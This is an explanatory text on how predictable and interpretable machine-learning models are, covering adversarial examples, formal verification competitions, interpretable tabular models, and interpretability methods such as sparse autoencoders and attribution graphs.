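The closest thing to a shortcut is speculative decoding, which many servers use to save time. A small, fast model guesses the large model's next few tokens, and the large model then checks the guesses all at once. Small models aren't accurate enough to guess whole answers this way. Gond and colleagues write that servers typically limit the guesses to between two and eight tokens at a time because the large model rejects so many.

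A developer might instead hope to predict the output from tests on similar inputs. This works only if similar inputs lead to similar outputs.

### Small changes to the input

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described what is probably the best-known counterexample. An image classifier identified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. They then changed the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier identified the image as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

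They attributed this to the large number of inputs. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and the typical weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 0.007 changes the sum by only 0.00007. But raising every value with a positive weight by 0.007, and lowering every value with a negative weight by the same amount, increases the sum by 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. In a logistic regression, that multiplies the odds by nearly 40,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.03, so a developer who tested the classifier with random noise would wrongly conclude that it was very stable.

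Real networks are more complex than simple weighted sums, but they often behave like them when the input changes slightly. Developers can train networks to resist such changes, though with limited success so far. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of 10,000 test images, a program had 1,000 seconds to try to prove that no small change to the pixels could make the answer wrong.

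| Network | Largest change per pixel value (scale 0–255) | Right on the original image | Right and proven stable | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

In the first row, subtracting the proven and unfinished cases from the correct ones leaves 10.9% of the images. The network classified these originals correctly, but some change too small to notice makes it wrong. The same subtraction gives 10.8% for the wide network, so its lower share of proofs is mostly due to unfinished checks. The third network, trained to withstand larger changes, is much less accurate even on unchanged images.

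These figures are for the worst possible change, so they don't measure how often ordinary camera noise would cause an error. An attacker can search for the worst change, but noise would produce it only by chance.

A user can ask the same question in many ways, and a developer who has seen the answer to one wording can't be sure of the answer to another. In the Feynman experiment, rounding differences were enough to change the answer, and replacing a word or adding a comma changes the numbers inside the model by far more.

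### Proving something about every input in a range

Formal verification can cover a whole range of inputs without running the model on each one. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and one output:

y = max(0, 2a − b)

Most image networks consist of many units that each compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. Suppose one unit computes y from 2a − b in this way, and the answer is "yes" if y is above 1. If a is between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2a is between 1.8 and 2.2. If b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the smallest possible value of 2a − b is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so y is also between 1.2 and 1.8, and the answer is "yes" for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

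With several units, this method can give a range that is too wide. Take

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

with x between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the method puts y between 0 and 2. But the two terms can't both be positive, and y is never actually above 1. If the requirement is that y stays below 1.5, the first attempt proves nothing.

A verifier can solve this by splitting the range. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the requirement. The best current verifiers combine such splitting with tighter bounds that track how the units depend on the same inputs.

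Splitting also makes verification slow. Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could in principle require 2^300 cases, although good bounds usually eliminate most of them. No method is likely to remove the problem entirely. Ladner and colleagues describe test networks, each built from a logical formula so that finding an input that violates the requirement means solving the formula. No known method solves all such formulas quickly.

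### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In the competition's main track, verifiers attempted 3,373 cases. Each case consisted of a network, a range of inputs, a requirement and a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved that the requirement held for the whole range of inputs in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108.

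The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and the 2026 competition had eleven.

Researchers propose the competition's cases with current tools in mind, so the 94% is not the share of networks in everyday use that verifiers can handle. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but only 18 cases involved the largest one, and some of those allowed just a single pixel to change. Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. The competition's track for image transformers used two networks that its proposers had deliberately kept small. Each had about 70,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as leading language models, and was right on only about 60% of the original images.

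Computing time is already a problem for medium-sized image networks. The stability tests described above included 60,000 checks across six networks, and 2,994 of them didn't finish. At 1,000 seconds each, those failures alone used about 35 days of computing time. For larger networks, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can switch to the previous section's method, conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

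Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a right one. Even so, they counted one result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They can't use this method to check a claim that no counterexample exists, and they hope eventually to require proofs that another program can verify.

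Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after each step. A proof that holds for the formula may therefore fail for the program if an output is extremely close to the threshold. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and the type of processor used to check counterexamples, which makes the checks repeatable. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether a borderline counterexample would be valid on another machine.

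### Proven stable, but not proven right

The developer of a driverless car wants to prove that its camera system answers "pedestrian" whenever there is a pedestrian in the picture. A verifier needs this requirement written as a condition on numbers, such as "y is above 1 whenever a is between 0.9 and 1.1". Nobody can write a condition on pixel values that picks out exactly the pictures with pedestrians. Such a condition could detect pedestrians by itself, so there would be little need for a trained model.

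Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker. They take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that the model's answer stays the same for every small change to the pixels. If the answer matches the label, the proof shows that the model is also right about the slightly changed pictures. Pictures taken on the road have no labels, so the same kind of proof cannot show that the answer is right. If the system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, a verifier may be able to prove that it would give the same wrong answer after any small change to the picture.

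The neighbourhood also contains far more images than anyone could test one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can go up or down by as much as 2, there are about 5^3072, or 10^2147, images in the range. The changes are still small. All these images look like the same photograph to a person, whereas a pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by much more than 2. One set of cases in the competition uses camera movements instead of pixel changes, which seems closer to what a car needs, but its examples are movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a microsecond.

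Some researchers describe realistic changes with a second trained network. In one set of cases, a network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier recognises them all. This covers more interesting changes, but the proof applies only to images that the second network can produce, so it does not cover real handwriting that slants in some other way.

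Another set of cases raises a similar difficulty with text. The task is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers generated many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and used verifiers to try to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box around these lists. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

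Proofs of correctness are more useful when people can state the requirement in terms of the inputs. One of the competition's oldest test problems is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify which advice is unacceptable in which situations. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One requirement is that the estimate must stay within a certain range for certain sensor readings. If a bank replaced its loan classifier with a network, a verifier could try to prove that an extra missed payment never lowers the score.

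## Is a model either interpretable or a black box?

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how a model produces its outputs. Most models lie between the loan classifier, which a bank employee can read in full in a minute, and a language model, which has more parameters than anyone can read. A model can also be easy to understand in one respect and hard in another.

People also call a model a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). If the bank refused to reveal its three parameters, its model would be a black box to customers. The bank could fix that at any time by publishing the parameters, but publishing a language model's parameters would not make the model understandable.

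### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

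The loan classifier has all three. Its calculation takes a few lines, its inputs are familiar, and the loss in logistic regression is shaped like a bowl, so training normally reaches the same lowest point wherever it starts.

Other models have only one or two. Suppose the bank buys data from a company that labels its features only V1 and V2. Anyone can apply the rule "refuse if V1 is above 3", but nobody at the bank knows what V1 means. Or suppose the bank predicts that an applicant will do whatever the most similar past borrowers did. Training then consists of storing the records, which is easy to understand. But to check one prediction by hand, an employee might have to compare the applicant with 150,000 borrowers.

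The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any model that a person can simulate as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The V1 rule is a counterexample, unless "simulating" a model includes understanding its inputs.

Lipton notes that people have none of these forms of transparency. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can step through the processes in the officer's brain that led to it.

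### From a rule list to a deep network

The bank could use many kinds of model for its loans (the examples below are invented). The simplest is a short rule list:

1. Refuse anyone with three or more missed payments.
2. Otherwise, refuse anyone with a debt ratio above 0.7 and at least one missed payment.
3. Otherwise, accept.

A loan officer can memorise this list and apply it without a calculator. But the list is crude, because it treats debt ratios of 0.69 and 0.71 differently and treats ratios of 0.71 and 2 the same.

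The linear model used so far makes finer distinctions. The officer now needs a calculator, but can still say how any change would affect the result. One more missed payment adds 1 to the weighted sum for every applicant, whatever their debt ratio. According to the philosopher Räz (2024) in *ML interpretability*, the special advantage of linear models is that anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. This holds for the sum but not for the probability. Adding 1 to the sum raises a probability of 0.31 to 0.55, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

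A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test might be whether the applicant's debt ratio is above 0.6. If it is, the tree rejects anyone with a missed payment. If not, it rejects only people with more than three missed payments. This is an interaction, because the effect of a missed payment depends on the debt ratio. The officer can follow any applicant's path through the tree and read out the reasons for the decision. However, the officer has to look at the whole tree to know how it treats everyone, because the rules for people with high debt ratios don't show how it treats the rest.

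An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each fixed weight with a curve. The contributions for missed payments might be:

| Missed payments | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 |

The first missed payment adds 1.1 and the third adds only 0.1. A single number no longer describes the feature's effect, so the officer has to read a graph. But because the model simply adds the features' contributions, the officer can read the graph for missed payments without considering debt.

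Such curves can reveal problems. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would probably have asked why.

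A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Suppose it has 500 trees, each with 100 endpoints. Each test still makes sense, such as whether the debt ratio is above 0.62, but a single applicant goes through about seven tests per tree, or about 3,500 in total. An employee could check any one of them, but would struggle to say how missed payments affect the output of the forest as a whole.

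In a deep network, even the individual steps have no evident meaning, because the numbers passed between units aren't labeled. Researchers have had partial success in working out what these numbers represent. Training is also harder to understand, because nobody can guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem. The bank can still compute any output and test the network, and may be able to prove some of its properties with a verifier.

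### When the type of model is misleading

Model types can be ranked by interpretability when the models are of ordinary size. Lipton argues that no type is inherently interpretable, and that a huge linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a person can work through the one-unit network y = max(0, 2a − b) in a few seconds.

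A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions about each applicant can have 2^20 endpoints, or about a million. An employee could check one applicant's decision in a few minutes by following the 20 answers, but could not realistically read the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing a model's size from the computation needed for one output.

Linear models become hard to read when their features overlap. Suppose two credit agencies, A and B, report almost the same debt ratio for everyone, and the bank uses both. Any of these sums would give nearly the same predictions:

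1.5 × A + 0 × B

0.75 × A + 0.75 × B

5 × A − 3.5 × B

If both agencies report 0.8, each sum is 1.2. But someone who reads the last version might conclude that a higher debt ratio at agency B makes an applicant safer. With hundreds of overlapping features, many weights could be misleading in this way. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes features such as old age.

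Räz accepts that this is a real problem, but regards it as a problem of learning about the world from the model, not of understanding the model. Strictly speaking, he is right, because the last sum shows exactly how the score would change if B rose while A stayed the same. But that almost never happens, so few readers would ask about the effect that the weight of −3.5 measures.

### Is the concept too vague to be useful?

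The philosopher Krishnan argued in *Against interpretability* (2020) that interpretability has no clear meaning, and questioned whether it is an important problem in its own right. This objection is serious because people expect interpretability to make models fair, trustworthy and open to challenge. Some of these goals don't require it. For example, a bank can check whether it wrongly refuses women more often than men by comparing error rates, without knowing how the model works.

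Räz agrees that interpretability isn't a single property, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. He lists four things that generally make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for individual features, and more complex interactions. These don't combine into one score. For example, a small tree has more interactions than an additive model, but its interactions are simple, and Räz sees no general answer to which is easier to understand. He compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof, but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof works.

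His answer works for specific claims, such as "this model has three features and no interactions". But he deliberately leaves out how training produced the model and whether the model matches the world, and regulators and patients often want to know these things. Krishnan's objection therefore still applies to a law or contract that requires a model to be "interpretable" without further detail.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, add that understanding depends on the audience. They describe a continuous spectrum, and a person's position on it depends partly on what they already know. Someone using a light switch only needs to know that flipping it turns on the bulb, while an electrician needs to know about circuits. Similarly, a refused applicant may only need to know that they would have got the loan without the missed payment, while the bank's auditor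 needs the whole formula.

If understanding depends on the audience, nobody can measure it from the model alone, and counting features or tree branches, as Räz's dimensions suggest, gives only a rough guide. But someone who can follow ten times as many rules as the average person still can't follow a billion. Lipton estimates that differences between people shift the boundary of what counts as simple by at most several orders of magnitude.

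### Testing whether people understand simpler models

Researchers can test whether people can do specific tasks with a model, rather than ask whether it is interpretable in general. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a study in which people saw formulas and answered multiple-choice questions about the output and about what would happen if one variable changed within a certain range. These questions roughly correspond to simulatability and decomposability, though the paper notes there is no standard way to measure either.

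*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, with help from a linear model unless they were in a comparison group that had none. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms, and everyone who had a model saw the same prediction. In the first two experiments, the researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a model that used two of the facts and others saw one that used all eight, and half of each group could see the weights.

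In the first experiment, with about 250 people in each group, the participants who saw two features and their weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported more confidence in the model than the group that saw eight features with hidden weights, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups followed the model's predictions equally closely, and both would have estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately by accepting those predictions.

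The researchers then tested whether people could spot a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. One might expect people who could see the weights to notice this more often. The results were:

| Experiment | People recruited | Set-up | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting this mistake |
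|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to US levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | about 400 | People saw the model's prediction first | People corrected it less |
| 4, with warning | about 400 | A message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms | No significant difference |

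Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the additional numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The last two experiments support this, because the disadvantage disappeared when people had considered the apartment first or when a message drew attention to it. They recommend that decision aids warn users about unusual cases and show the weights only on request.

The experiments tested members of the public on a linear model and only a few unusual apartments, so the results may not apply to a trained loan officer. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found a limit to the benefits of simplicity, with no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to tell which model is more accurate. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

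The apartment experiments also give evidence for readable models. The researchers knew which apartments would fool the model because they had seen its large weight for bathrooms. They write that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box. This fits Sokol and Flach's view, because the same weights helped an expert looking for faults in advance but distracted a member of the public trying to price an apartment.

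### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, this rule list had similar true and false positive rates:

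1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Although it looks hand-written, an algorithm called CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of:

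share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ. With a λ of 0.01, an additional rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

A shorter model also reduces the chance of clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. A judge who can read the model can see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

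The comparison with COMPAS is good evidence against secrecy, but it doesn't show that a short rule list can match the best complex model. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that people could probably read it if the company published it. To show that simple models can match complex ones, she relies on other studies of reoffending and on her own experience. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

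Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Krishnan's objection applies to this rule, because someone would have to decide whether a tree with 200 endpoints counts as interpretable, and Rudin accepts that no definition fits every field. Her weaker proposal, that companies must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, depends less on how interpretability is defined.

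### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful columns, such as loan records. The strongest interpretable model on such data is often the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can include some interactions between pairs of features. It is usually compared with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

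Several studies find almost no difference:

- In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.843 on the main version of a heart disease task. Boosted trees, a neural network and a large pretrained model scored between 0.843 and 0.844. The EBM needed 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, and the pretrained model about 19 minutes.
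- *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average area under the ROC curve of 0.919 for EBMs on 40 datasets, compared with 0.917 for two kinds of boosted trees. The EBM's lead came from 16 artificial datasets. On the other 24, all three averaged about 0.91.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model, including EBMs, on 51 carefully chosen datasets. The best results came from systems that combine several different models, and such a combination is harder to understand than any of its parts. The main ranking uses Elo ratings, best known from chess, which reflect how often one model beats another.

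This doesn't contradict the other studies. Elo ratings don't depend on how much a model wins by, so a complex system could come first by narrowly winning most comparisons. Whether a tiny margin matters depends on the use. It might matter to a lender with a million customers but not to a judge.

The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes similarly mixed evidence. In one study of 16 tasks from drug research, black boxes were more accurate than simpler models, but only to a limited extent. Another study, on public policy, found no direct trade-off.

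The choice among readable models matters too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall, but for yes-or-no predictions most of the others performed about equally well. A dataset's characteristics didn't predict which method would do best, so a developer has to try several. A method that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with only slightly lower accuracy. However, methods that aim for compact models take longer to train. Billa and colleagues compared readability only within families of models, by counting weights or branches, because they knew of no objective way to compare a tree with a formula.

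All of these comparisons use tabular data. For photographs, Rudin acknowledges that deep networks are much more accurate, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them. No short rule list can translate a sentence, so for language the practical choice is between networks that are harder or easier to interpret.

### Networks built to be easier to read

Some researchers design networks so that people can read part of the computation. *XNNTab* (2025) does this for tables with a sparse autoencoder, a method that splits a network's internal numbers into more specific features, which people may be able to name. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate into a number between 0 and 1. The averages over its seven datasets are:

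| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.827 |
| XNNTab | 0.809 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.806 |
| Decision tree | 0.758 |
| Logistic regression | 0.580 |

The readable design scored no lower than an ordinary network, but boosted trees scored higher on six of the seven datasets. The largest gap was 0.942 to 0.878. These scores don't measure whether people understand the internal features. Testing that would take experiments like the one with the apartments.

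*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that NAMformer, a transformer for tabular data, performs about as well as a similar black-box model while showing each feature's separate effect. These effects don't show how features act in combination, so the network is only partly interpretable.

### Readable models still make false positives

The Florida rule list is about as readable as a trained model can be, but its false positive rate is similar to COMPAS's. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those the police won't arrest in the next two years. A 19-year-old man can see exactly why the list flags him and how to check it, but neither he nor the developer can tell from the list whether the prediction is right.

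## Why do learned features resist a full explanation?

Unlike the Florida rule list, a deep network can combine its inputs in a vast number of ways, and it forms internal features during training that have no names. Researchers can now recover some of these features and trace how they contribute to a single output, but much of the computation remains unexplained.

### Effects that belong to several features at once

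Suppose a bank looks for card fraud using two facts, the country where the customer lives and the country where the purchase takes place. Each is either France or Brazil. A purchase is suspicious if the countries differ and normal otherwise, so neither fact is a sign of fraud by itself.

An additive model can't represent this rule. It assigns one number to the home country and one to the purchase country, then adds them to score the purchase. The two kinds of matching purchase use the same four numbers as the two kinds of mismatched purchase, so each pair of scores has the same total. The model therefore can't give both mismatches a high score and both matches a low one.

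A network can represent the rule with a few units, because even a single unit can contain an interaction. In the earlier example, y = max(0, 2a − b), raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 raises y from 1 to 1.2 if b is 0, but leaves y at 0 if b is 2. In a unit with 50 inputs, the effect of each input can depend on the other 49.

Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. An employee who spent one minute on each would need about 20 hours for the pairs and 327 hours for the triples. There are about 10^15 combinations of all sizes, which would take two billion years at the same rate.

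These numbers exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a rule that involves many features can still be easy to describe. "Answer yes if an even number of the 50 boxes have a tick" is an interaction of all 50 features, but it fits in one sentence. But nobody knows in advance which combinations a network uses, or whether a short rule describes them. Any method that gives each feature its own share of the output, as Shapley values do, also has to divide joint effects among the features by some convention.

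### Features that nobody chose

In a deep network, later units work with numbers that earlier units have computed. The loss doesn't depend on whether those numbers match concepts people use, so training can produce features that match no such concept.

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell weed seeds from good seeds, using equal numbers of photographs of each. By accident, 90% of the weed seeds lie on a white tray, but only 10% of the good seeds do. A network that detects only the tray will be right 90% of the time. It will do equally well on test photographs from the same collection, so the developer won't notice the problem. If the network is then used in a sorting machine that carries every seed on a grey belt, it will classify them all as good.

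The doctor in the earlier pneumonia example could question the role of asthma because asthma was a named input. Here the inputs are pixels, and "white tray" exists only as a pattern in the numbers inside the network. To find it, the developer has to work out what those numbers represent.

### More features than neurons

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single unit, or neuron, often responds to a mixture of many unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to explain a network by studying one neuron at a time to see which inputs give it a high value, although that method has worked for some neurons in image networks. Researchers think that one reason for the mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

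For example, three features can share two neurons:

| Feature | Value of neuron 1 | Value of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three rows, drawn as arrows, point 120 degrees apart. Someone who looks only at neuron 1 and sees −0.5 can't tell whether B or C is present. The next layer can distinguish them because it uses both neurons. To test for a feature, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a threshold of 0 picks out the right feature.

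When A and B are both present, their values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests for A and B each give only 0.5. When all three features are present, their values cancel out and both neurons are at 0, the same as when no features are present. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together, which is plausible for language because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

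Large networks have room for many more features. With 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, where 1 means they are identical. Thousands of features can therefore share the neurons with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe the standard method, which has these steps:

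1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the numbers at one layer. Call the list for one token h.
2. An encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), which is usually much longer than h. The function σ allows no negative strengths and sets most of them to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers from the few active features: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.
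4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty. The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the penalty discourages the use of many features at once.
5. A person or another language model looks at the text that activates each feature and describes what it has in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran their main experiments on a layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 16,384 features. For each token, their encoder kept only the 64 strongest features, or 0.4%.

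The two-neuron example shows how reconstruction can go wrong. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three rows of the table, and the encoder replaces negative results with zero. If only A is present, the strengths are 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the neuron values exactly. If A and B are both present, the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features are active, but the rebuilt values are half as large as they should be. The reconstruction loss is 0.25, a quarter of what it would be if the decoder returned zeros. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but the rebuilt values would then be twice as large as they should be when only A is present.

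Real autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of a model's activations, and that part may contain information the model uses. Even a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the model's own. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others in which autoencoders trained on language models with random, untrained parameters still produced features with plausible descriptions.

### Do repeated runs find the same features?

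An autoencoder can learn different features from the same model when it is trained again with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared such runs on several language models. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, different runs had only 30% of their features in common. If the autoencoder were discovering features that were already in the model, the runs should have found the same ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's internal numbers, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

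Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer and checked whether each feature from one run reappeared in the other 95. They counted two features as the same if their directions differed by less than about 46 degrees, which rarely happens by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This is much higher than the other study's 30%, but the two studies used different models and very different numbers of features, so the comparison doesn't show that the method has improved.

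The average also describes few features, since many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features mattered less. They are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing them still barely affected the reconstruction and made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

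The automatic descriptions of the two groups differed as well:

| Word in the description | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

The features that fail to reappear are often about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The language model GPT-5 distinguished stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

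As a group, the unstable features cover similar directions in every run, so they aren't just noise. One surveyor might describe places by their distance east and north of a church, and another by their distance northeast and northwest. Both can locate every place, and neither pair of directions is more real than the other. Similarly, a researcher may be able to show that a layer contains some information without being able to say which single feature carries it.

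Researchers can at least make the list more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed the layer nearly as well as ordinary ones.

### Tracing one output

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a prompt to its answer. To trace this, Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others. In one example, a small language model with 18 layers has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly continues with "DAG". The graph takes several steps:

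1. The researchers train a transcoder to imitate the network's feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, but a transcoder predicts a part's output from its input. Like an autoencoder, it uses features that are mostly zero.
2. They put the transcoder in place of those parts. This gives a replacement model made of more readable pieces.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
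4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its strength by the weight between them. A strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1. These contributions add up, just as −2, 1.2 and 1 did in the loan classifier.
5. They delete the parts of the graph that matter least. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs only 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

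In the "DAG" graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter, which in turn lead to features that promote "DAG". Other features respond when the text is inside an acronym. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The graph can therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why.

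The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match is no evidence that the replacement works like the original. Without the error terms, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases, though the test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the strength of a feature, and later features and the output mostly changed as the graph predicted.

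Even after the deletions, a graph for one token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so people still have to group similar features to get a readable diagram. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from that quarter.

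### Reading words from the middle of a model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method that needs no labelling afterwards. The Jacobian lens measures how a tiny change to the numbers at one layer would affect the tokens that the model produces, immediately or later, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, a change in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token. A researcher can then compare the numbers at a layer with these directions and list the words that fit best.

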